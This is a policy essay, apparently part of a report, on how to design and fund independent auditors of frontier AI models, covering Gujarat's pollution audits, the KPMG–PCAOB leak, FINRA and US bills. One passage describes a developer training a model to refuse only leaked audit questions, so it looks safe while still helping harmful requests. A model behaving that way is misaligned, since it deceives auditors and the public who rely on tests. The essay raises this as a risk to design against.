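A levy paid by only a few AI companies is vulnerable to their lobbying. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones, so five companies could easily agree to lobby for a lower levy. A cap on each company's share would be of limited help. Under the 20% limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their review body, four developers could cover at most 80% of the budget. Public money could cover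 the rest, but it would make the body more dependent on ministers.

A levy also achieves little if the developer still chooses its auditor. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI companies will shop for lenient auditors, as bond sellers shopped for favourable ratings before 2008. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, which Anthropic has also endorsed. Someone other than the company would then have to assign the auditor.

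### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for assigned auditors and pooled fees comes from Indian factories. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measured pollutants in the plant's air and water and reported the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the next contract.

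The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The economists put 233 of them, chosen at random, under different rules:

| | Usual rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | No regular re-checks | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of readings |
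| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were picking convenient numbers, not just measuring badly.

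Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' pollution also fell, on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Accurate reports mattered to those plants because the regulator could order them to close.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement probably came from the incentives, then, and not from hiring more honest people. This is a strong reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. However, the plants got all the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the common fund might see a much smaller improvement.

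Random assignment would also be a weaker safeguard in AI. An auditor randomly assigned among hundreds of plants had little reason to please any one of them. If three qualified teams audit five developers, every team will soon audit every developer again, and a team that hopes for consulting work can still be lenient. The law would have to bar auditors from selling other services to developers.

Pollution is also easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest teams may disagree about how much a model helps hackers because they used different prompts or test networks. Paying AI auditors to match a re-check could lead them all to use the same flawed test. It would be safer to use re-checks to find misreporting, and not to set pay.

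Re-checks would still be useful for a public body that employs its own testers. If an auditor misreports ten results in one audit and another team repeats a random fifth of all results, the team has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of the ten. If the body instead re-checked a random fifth of whole audits, that chance would be only 20%. The body would need continued access to the exact model version tested, since re-checking an updated version would give little evidence about the original results.

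### Jobs before and after public service

Random checks work only if the company doesn't know in advance what the auditors will check. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, learned what its regulator would check from people who had moved between the firm and the regulator.

That regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a sample of each large firm's audits of listed companies, and KPMG had been doing badly in them. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A second official passed him more information before she also joined the firm. A third, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017.

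KPMG staff then reviewed audits on the 2016 list and improved the audit files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came out in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it inside the firm, and KPMG dismissed those involved. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, in a settlement that also covered cheating in staff training tests.

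An AI audit body's test questions would be an equally valuable secret. A developer that obtained them could train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the model would then look safe in the audit while still helping people who worded their requests differently. The KPMG case suggests that the developer wouldn't have to pay anyone for the questions, because the hope of a job can be enough to make someone leak them.

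The hope of a later job with an AI developer is harder for auditors to resist because there are so few developers. An accountant who offends one large firm can apply to three others and to thousands of ordinary companies, but a specialist in getting round the safeguards of frontier models may have only a handful of possible employers that pay well, and may still own shares in one of them.

A cooling-off rule should therefore apply both when auditors join and when they leave. New auditors would sell their shares in developers and stay off audits of their former employer for perhaps two years. Departing auditors would wait a year before working for any frontier developer. The body should pay them for that year, because an unpaid ban on nearly all the best jobs in their field would deter good people from joining. Nguyen and colleagues propose going further by making evaluation a profession,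 with stable careers and scholarships that students repay through public service.

Such a rule would have stopped the first official from joining KPMG within weeks of leaving the regulator. It might not have stopped the third, who still worked for the regulator and could have waited a year for his reward. The audit body would also need to limit who can see each set of questions, record who opens them, and choose the final set at random shortly before the test.

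### Access to the models

Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to soften their reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful with companies "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

An auditor who loses access to one frontier AI company can learn less from similar companies than an inspector in most fields could. Only a model's developer can show an auditor its unreleased versions, and tests of a rival's model are a poor substitute. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A company can therefore refuse access at each new release.

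With a statutory right of access, the body does not have to ask companies for access. Such a right would also bring AI into line with other industries. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or read accounts.

A company can comply with such a law and still obstruct the audit, for instance by supplying an older version of the model or answering questions slowly. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff. That standard would be easier to enforce than a right to "adequate" access, because an auditor could compare its access with the staff's. The law could also require the company to submit a fingerprint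 of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. Auditors could then check whether the company released the version they tested.

Control over publication can be as valuable to a company as control over access. Raji and colleagues cite a consultancy's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue controlled how the results were released, and outsiders ended up with conflicting accounts of the findings. The researchers' letter therefore asks companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control.

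### Expertise

Developers usually know better than anyone else how their models work and fail, so an audit body will have to ask them for help. The people who help may then shape the tests.

Companies can capture a regulator without corruption, as the US Food and Drug Administration shows. Raji and colleagues write that the agency has struggled to assess medical devices that use AI, and has largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks, which rely on limited data from the past. An AI audit body with too few engineers would probably do the same. Its reports could be accurate but cover only what the developer already knew how to measure.

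Many of the people who have trained a very large model work for a few companies, so a body that audits frontier AI has fewer independent experts to draw on than a regulator of brokers, which can find them in thousands of firms and universities. Borrowing experts from a rival developer replaces one conflict of interest with another, since the rival may gain if the audited model's release is delayed.

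Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who pays for it. Companies could fund shared testing equipment and lend engineers to build it, but only funders outside the industry could pay for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Research institutes and civil rights groups would run the evaluations. The division makes sense because a weak definition of safety can let a dangerous model pass for years, whereas anyone who finds a fault in a tool can repair it. But the protection is incomplete, since the engineers who build the equipment also decide what it can measure.

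Random re-checks of the body's results help detect this kind of capture if the people doing them have a different background from its staff. University researchers or testers from another country could check some of the results with their own methods. If they regularly found dangers that the body had missed, the body would know that it had learned too many of its methods from the developers.

### A shared outlook

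Auditors may come to see risks as developers do, even if the auditors' own money, careers and access are secure. Both groups read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, an auditor can easily spend years talking mainly to people who think fast progress is inevitable, or that one kind of danger matters far more than others.

In September 2026, a Center for Democracy & Technology paper co-written by Miranda Bogen warned about capture. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper also says that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, an audit body could be strict about biological weapons without checking whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

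A small body might reasonably begin with the dangers that could kill the most people, so leaving out other harms isn't necessarily capture. It becomes suspicious if the companies chose the agenda and the body can't explain the omission.

This kind of capture is the hardest to resist because no rule prevents people from agreeing with each other. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protecting money for assessing privacy and other rights. Assigning teams at random would also stop the same auditors from growing close to one developer. The earlier calculation for boards also applies here, so extra members add little protection if the same influences sway them all.

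### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test frontier models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested modelling the body on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from the industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

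Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would first develop the tests in consultation with the companies and later write secret ones itself. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

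Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Eastland and Cook cite unnamed people in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, who said the new regulator would report to the SEC. Technology and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. President Trump had not yet seen the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the body or what it would test.

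### How FINRA works

Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, so its fees are much more like a levy than a donation. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists operating revenue of $1,663 million. About 60% came from regulatory fees, 23% from charges for services such as examinations, and 17% from contract work, mostly for exchanges and a shared record of market trades. The main regulatory fees rise with members' revenue and the volume of share trading, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

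FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* records $74.2 million in fines imposed in 2025, which FINRA can spend only on certain purposes, such as investor education. That rule is worth copying because an auditor that could pay salaries out of fines would have a reason to find fault.

FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. The board itself appoints them from a nominating committee's candidates, and they may serve at most two consecutive three-year terms, according to a FINRA announcement of four appointments. Richard Ketchum, who then ran FINRA, argued in 2010 that most board members should not have to worry about being re-elected by the member firms. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes him describing this as a significant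 change from FINRA's predecessor.

### Industry money and its price

There is a serious case for the FINRA model. Industry fees could pay for engineers and computing power on a scale few legislatures would approve, and member companies could explain new techniques long before they appeared in textbooks. FINRA also shows that a body can punish people in the industry that funds it. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the securities business and suspended another 235.

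FINRA expelled only one firm that year and suspended four. Its record is therefore better evidence that such a body will discipline individual brokers and small firms than that it will confront a company providing a fifth of its budget. FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Capture might explain part of that fall, but so might better conduct or a change in priorities.

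Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable if its designers settle the conflicts of interest first. Like Siegel-Singh, they see a parallel with bond ratings. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually turns away from the public's priorities. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* goes further, arguing that the industry already has substantial control over FINRA despite its board's public majority. PIABA represents lawyers who act for investors against brokers, so it has an interest in the argument.

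FINRA has since given the critics a better example by asking the SEC, on 2 November 2026, to let industry members outnumber public members on its board by one or two seats. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) traces the existing safeguards to a 1996 case against FINRA's predecessor, which also ran the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC found that the predecessor had failed to police that market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work.

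FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now make enforcement decisions. The proposal would keep the public majority on the audit committee but allow an industry majority on the nominating committee. The nominating committee proposes the public members and the board appoints them, so the industry could end up choosing the people who are supposed to balance its influence.

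Whatever the SEC decides, a public majority is weak protection for an AI auditor if the auditor can ask to have it removed. The legislature should fix the majority in law and have someone outside the body choose the public members. It should also pair each company's payments with access to its models for several years, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

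A FINRA for AI could also protect its largest members from competition. The Center for Democracy & Technology calls this danger "regulatory moats", meaning rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but any that built a model to compete with Google's would face tests that their rivals had helped to write. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, AI might become safer, but the agreement could also look much like a cartel.

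A broker has asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary procedure (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). A ruling against FINRA could also make it harder for a private AI body to penalise anyone.

The White House had not publicly adopted the plan by early December 2026. It later signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, under which the companies hire external auditors. The accord has no common fund and nobody to assign the auditors. These are the two features that the Gujarat experiment changed first, so in both respects the accord resembles the earlier system, which produced false readings.

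### Ministers who want national companies to win

A government can lobby the audit body on a company's behalf. Ministers may see a frontier developer as a source of tax, investment and military strength, and if the country has only one or two such companies, an unfavourable audit of one can look like a national defeat. Ministers rarely have this kind of sympathy for an ordinary manufacturer.

In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity an hour before it was due to take place. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

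The order would not have made any company submit a model. A leaked draft let companies choose whether to give the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, and expressly ruled out a licensing scheme. Few industries could get three such calls through to a president in under a day. The timing of the calls doesn't prove that they changed Trump's mind, though, and an elected president is entitled to weigh competition against safety.

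Chinese competition came up again in July. Eastland and Cook report that the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, led officials to speed up their work on clearer rules. Sacks instead blamed the Chinese success on America "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models. An audit body can expect to hear this argument whenever a foreign rival releases an impressive model.

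Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that AI needs independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A private body would be further from the president, but under the plan the White House reviewed, it would report to the SEC, whose commissioners the president can probably dismiss at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Moving the auditors out of government would then leave them exposed to industry influence without fully protecting them from the president.

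The law can at least keep the promotion of AI out of the auditors' job. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics had complained for years that promotion weakened regulation. An AI audit body should have no duty to help the industry grow, and its findings should not mention foreign competition. A minister who thinks the country must accept a risk to stay ahead can say so in public and take responsibility for it.

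Testers in another country could also re-check some findings, and they would have less reason to protect the company because it isn't their own country's. They would need the first government's cooperation, and the White House reportedly withdrew its cooperation when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain.

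## Should the public body test models itself or supervise private auditors?

A public body can audit frontier models with its own staff, or it can license private auditors and check their work. This choice largely determines how big the body is and whom it employs. A body that tests models needs engineers, computing power and secure premises for handling models without their safeguards. A body that supervises auditors needs inspectors to sample their files, and lawyers to deal with licence applications and disciplinary cases.

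The choice also affects the body's form. A testing body mainly produces findings, which a single head or a board can decide on. A supervisor can put an audit firm out of business by revoking its licence, so it needs some court procedures, such as hearings and appeals, whether a single head or a board leads it.

Australia plans to have its public institute do the testing, while a British parliamentary committee wants a regulator that can also demand private verification. In the US Congress, one bill would license private assessors and another would send models to an intelligence agency for testing.

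### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in nine regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

An audit in this scheme has three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

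To explain such differences, Stein and colleagues rated the industries low, medium or high on seven factors, each with a rough measure:

| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of technical standards, and the share still in development |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register |
| Public attention | Number of news search results |
| Market concentration | An index based on firms' market shares |
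| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classifications |
| Rarity of the skills | Auditors' salaries |

If a low rating counts as 1 and a high rating as 3, cybersecurity at nuclear plants averages 2.66, aviation 2.43, and company accounts and radio devices 1.43 each. Public bodies generally do more of the work where the market is concentrated and an audit is "critical", meaning that the risks are large or uncertain, the claims are costly to check and the information is sensitive.

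Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for policymakers:

1. **Criticality.** If the audit is critical, it needs a public body or an auditor whom the state appoints.
2. **Efficiency.** If it is not, the question is who has the staff, skills and access, or can build them most cheaply. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. **Suitable auditor.** The answers to the first two steps determine which kind of auditor fits.

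Public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models. These tests examine a model's inner workings or use extensive extra tools to find out what it can do, and their results might help an attacker. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

### How many people would it need?

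Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They counted the staff who do comparable work in other industries, then scaled the numbers to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from the 1,800 people who do this work in aviation gave an estimate of 600 to 900 staff, and scaling from the 1,200 in medical devices gave 100 to 200. In both fields, 70–90% of the staff are technical specialists.

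The scaling is fragile because it starts from only 40 people who audit cybersecurity at nuclear plants and produces an estimate of 1,250 to 2,000 auditors for AI. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough first estimates and accept that an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

A simpler calculation also suggests hundreds of staff. If testing a model for a single threat takes up to a dozen auditors, and five developers each need tests for four threats at the same time, the work would take up to 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people. Britain's AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre's budget of about $10 million would give 240 people roughly $42,000 each for pay, computing and everything else.

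### Does the pattern show what works?

Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, and then looked at which auditors each industry uses. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes is effective, so a regime whose auditors suit its industry can still fail.

Financial securities, for example, score only 1.5, which suggests using private auditors, yet private rating agencies failed badly there before 2008. Heavy public involvement can also fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

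The scores also don't establish where AI belongs. Stein and colleagues were so unsure about AI's risks that they gave it a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the gap between radio devices and nuclear plants and extends beyond it. Their advice is conditional on policymakers agreeing that the risks are high and uncertain, in which case the state should run the sensitive tests itself. This rule is sensible, but the case for it rests on the danger of the information and the harm a mistake could do, and much less on the evidence from the nine industries.

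### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They argue that this avoids letting companies audit themselves, without depending entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and agility. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, so they could do the same with accredited AI auditors.

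Both proposals want private firms to do much of the work under public supervision, and Robert Trager of Oxford is an author of both. They differ mainly on the most sensitive tests. Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors see a model's inner workings, its training process and the company's decision records, whereas Stein and colleagues would involve the state directly whenever the risks are critical.

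Private firms have the advantage in speed and capacity. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, return after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts. A civil service with fixed pay scales and yearly budgets would struggle to staff this work. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies are inflexible, and suggest that these bodies draw on a pool of accredited outside experts.

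But private auditors usually get their flexibility by charging the companies they audit, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which stand to gain from a bigger market for audits.

Another argument for private auditors is that a single public tester would have too much power. It would write the tests, have access to every frontier model and decide which companies passed. A mistake in its methods, or a minister who influenced it, would affect every finding. Several auditors with different methods are less likely to all miss the same danger.

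This is an advantage, but licensing moves some of the power to the supervisor. A supervisor that can close any auditing firm can put pressure on all of them, and so can a minister who controls the supervisor. A government that chooses private auditors to avoid concentrating power therefore still has to protect the supervisor from control by ministers. The auditors' methods will also become alike if the supervisor approves only one kind of test.

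A supervisor that never tests models will find it hard to recognise a bad audit. It can check that a firm's file is complete and its staff are qualified, but it may not notice that the test was too easy. The public body should at least keep enough engineers to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

The balance can change over time. Stein and colleagues found that in fields such as aviation and medical devices, public bodies first learned from their access to companies, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually let private auditors do more. A government could follow the same order with AI, first testing for the worst dangers itself and then handing each test to private auditors once it became routine. It would be harder to start with private auditors and build public expertise later, because the audit firms would by then have hired most of the people who can do the work.

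### The FRONTIER Act: a licensed market

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, takes the private route. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would create two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years:

- **Large developers** have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. They would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework.
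- **Very large developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether their precautions were good enough and report at least every six months. Its work would cover models used only inside the company.

Precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. To apply this test, private assessors would have to make the kind of judgement that Kalkar and colleagues did not want them to make. They would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a terrible attack, which is the kind of decision voters normally expect politicians to make.

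A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the assessors. Applicants would submit their proposed tests and methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rule would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also tempt them to report every conceivable flaw to protect their licences, which would make serious warnings harder to find.

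Under the bill, a careless assessor would risk little beyond its licence. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its assessor only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence does provide some accountability, but less than Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, suggested when it praised the bill for supporting verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

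The bill handles reporting better. The assessor must send each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company can't hold back an unwelcome one. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, though the under secretary can review them.

The company would also choose its own assessor, as the Gujarat factories did. The bill forbids tying a yearly auditor's pay to the result, but a company could still hire someone else next time. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, but the bill doesn't require regular or random re-checks. OpenAI, one of the companies that would face these reviews, has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

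The bill also does not directly require a company to make the changes an assessor recommends. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A company that refuses access or fails to reply could be fined up to $1 million a day. A company that replied on time but changed nothing might avoid a fine, unless the under secretary's rules covered this case or the risk became urgent.

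### Who would run the system?

The under secretary would have major responsibilities but little institutional support. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The bill sets no term and no protection from dismissal, so the office would have a single head with none of an auditor general's safeguards.

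Funding is just as uncertain. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, allowed higher pay for technical experts, and given most of these duties to the director of the existing American testing centre, which the new bill doesn't mention. The new bill authorises no money, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and licensing. Supervising auditors costs less than testing models, but an office without inspectors would have to accept the auditors' findings without checking them.

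The bill would give Congress an independent view of the market for assessors. Every year GAO would report to a committee in each chamber on how many assessors had licences, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the industry. But its task would not include re-testing models, and the bill gives it no new right to see the assessors' files, so it might report that the market was healthy even if the tests were weak.

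The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons, send Congress a copy within three days and offer the company a hearing. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. In June, Anthropic received an order without specific details. The new rules would prevent such an order only if the government's reason was an imminent catastrophe rather than another security concern.

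### What has happened to the bill?

By September the bill had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they will decide whether it returns and in what form.

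The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. A week later there was still no new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

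The July bill has no end date, so its ban would last until Congress changed it. Critics sometimes describe the ban as lasting three years, a limit that comes from the earlier draft. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The ban would matter for the design of audit bodies because states can try different designs. If the federal government set up a weak licensing office and also stopped the states from building stronger ones, nobody would learn whether another design worked better.

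### Review by an intelligence agency

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to test models itself. He argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

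Under their bill, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. Substantial changes to a model would trigger another review.

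Gottheimer has a point about secrecy. A useful test may involve classified knowledge about real weapons or networks, and the fewer people who see the results, the better. But the US government already clears private contractors for defence work, and it could hire cleared specialists to run tests under its control. Capacity is a problem for the NSA too, because it would need enough people to test every covered model within the deadline.

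The NSA would be a poor source of public assurance. It belongs to the Defense Department and its work is secret, so outsiders would probably see a decision and little of the evidence. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might see a model's hacking ability as a useful tool as well as a danger, which could affect how much it told the developer or the public. Because the review concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, somebody else would have to check whether the company's safety team had the power to stop a release.

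If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Portugal's automatic approval of contracts has the same weakness. A president who didn't want to obstruct the industry could leave the NSA short of testers and let the deadline pass.

A third bill, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let another department, Homeland Security, shut down systems after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

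### State proposals and the White House accord

California legislators have proposed two ways of supervising private auditors. Under one, SB 813 as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general could have designated private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That would have encouraged developers to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and a mistaken certificate could have left victims without compensation.

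A more modest California bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Customers can use a register like this to see who is in the business, and complaints may reveal the worst firms. But the agency can't show that an audit was right unless someone on its staff is able to check the work. California then turned to an executive order, and an expert group was due to report in November 2026.

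The voluntary White House accord, which lets the six companies choose both the auditors and the standards, has the least public supervision. It may still be useful if the auditors get good access and publish their findings, but no licensing office could discipline an auditor who didn't publish.

| Proposal | Who examines the company | Public body and its form | Who receives the findings | Who pays the examiner |
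|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private assessors, chosen by the developer | Under secretary at the Commerce Department; single head without protected tenure | Under secretary and developer; a redacted version for the public | The developer |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | An intelligence agency under one head | Government and developer | Probably taxpayers |
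| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Designated private organisations | Attorney general; a single elected head | Attorney general | Probably the developer |
| California AB 1405 (2025 form) | Enrolled private auditors | State agency that keeps a register | The client | The client |
| White House accord | Private auditors, chosen by the company | None with legal powers over the auditors | No reporting line set by law | The company |

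None of these proposals creates a board or a court, and only the FRONTIER Act gives GAO a role. Companies would pay their own examiners under all of them except the NSA review. The industry would also fund a FINRA-style body, but that body would at least employ the testers itself.

### The disputed release under the two federal bills

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a licensed assessor reports the disputed finding two weeks before launch. The company has 14 days to answer, so it could wait until launch day to reply. The under secretary would see the finding before the launch but would have no power to delay it.

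The assessor can speed things up only by deciding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A model's success in breaking into a practice network may suggest that people could use it to do great harm, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. An assessor that hoped to keep the company as a client could reasonably decide that the evidence fell short.

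The bill weakens one of the company's objections, that rival models already give as much help. It excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but finding it in another general-purpose AI model doesn't count. If the assessor referred the case, the secretary could suspend the release while the auditors repeated their tests with the final filters. The secretary could also let the release go ahead by doing nothing, and the bill doesn't require a public explanation for not acting.

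Under Gottheimer's bill, the company couldn't plan to launch the model two weeks after handing it over, unless the NSA finished early. The agency would have at least a month to test the filters and build more realistic networks, which should settle much of the dispute. But if it then cleared the model, the public would probably have to take its word for it.

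## Does the form of an audit body change its results or the trust in them?

No study has convincingly shown that a national auditor works better under a single head than as a board or a court. Researchers have repeatedly found that countries with audit courts appear more corrupt, but this may well be due to their histories rather than their auditors. The credibility of a finding about an AI model probably depends more on how the auditors measure and how much outsiders can check than on the form of the audit body.

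### What the cross-country studies found

Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, made the first comparison of this kind, using data on up to 40 countries. They found that differences in the auditors' independence, mandate, implementation record and organisational model had no clear effect on fiscal policy, productivity, government effectiveness or corruption, except that perceived corruption was significantly higher where the auditor was a court.

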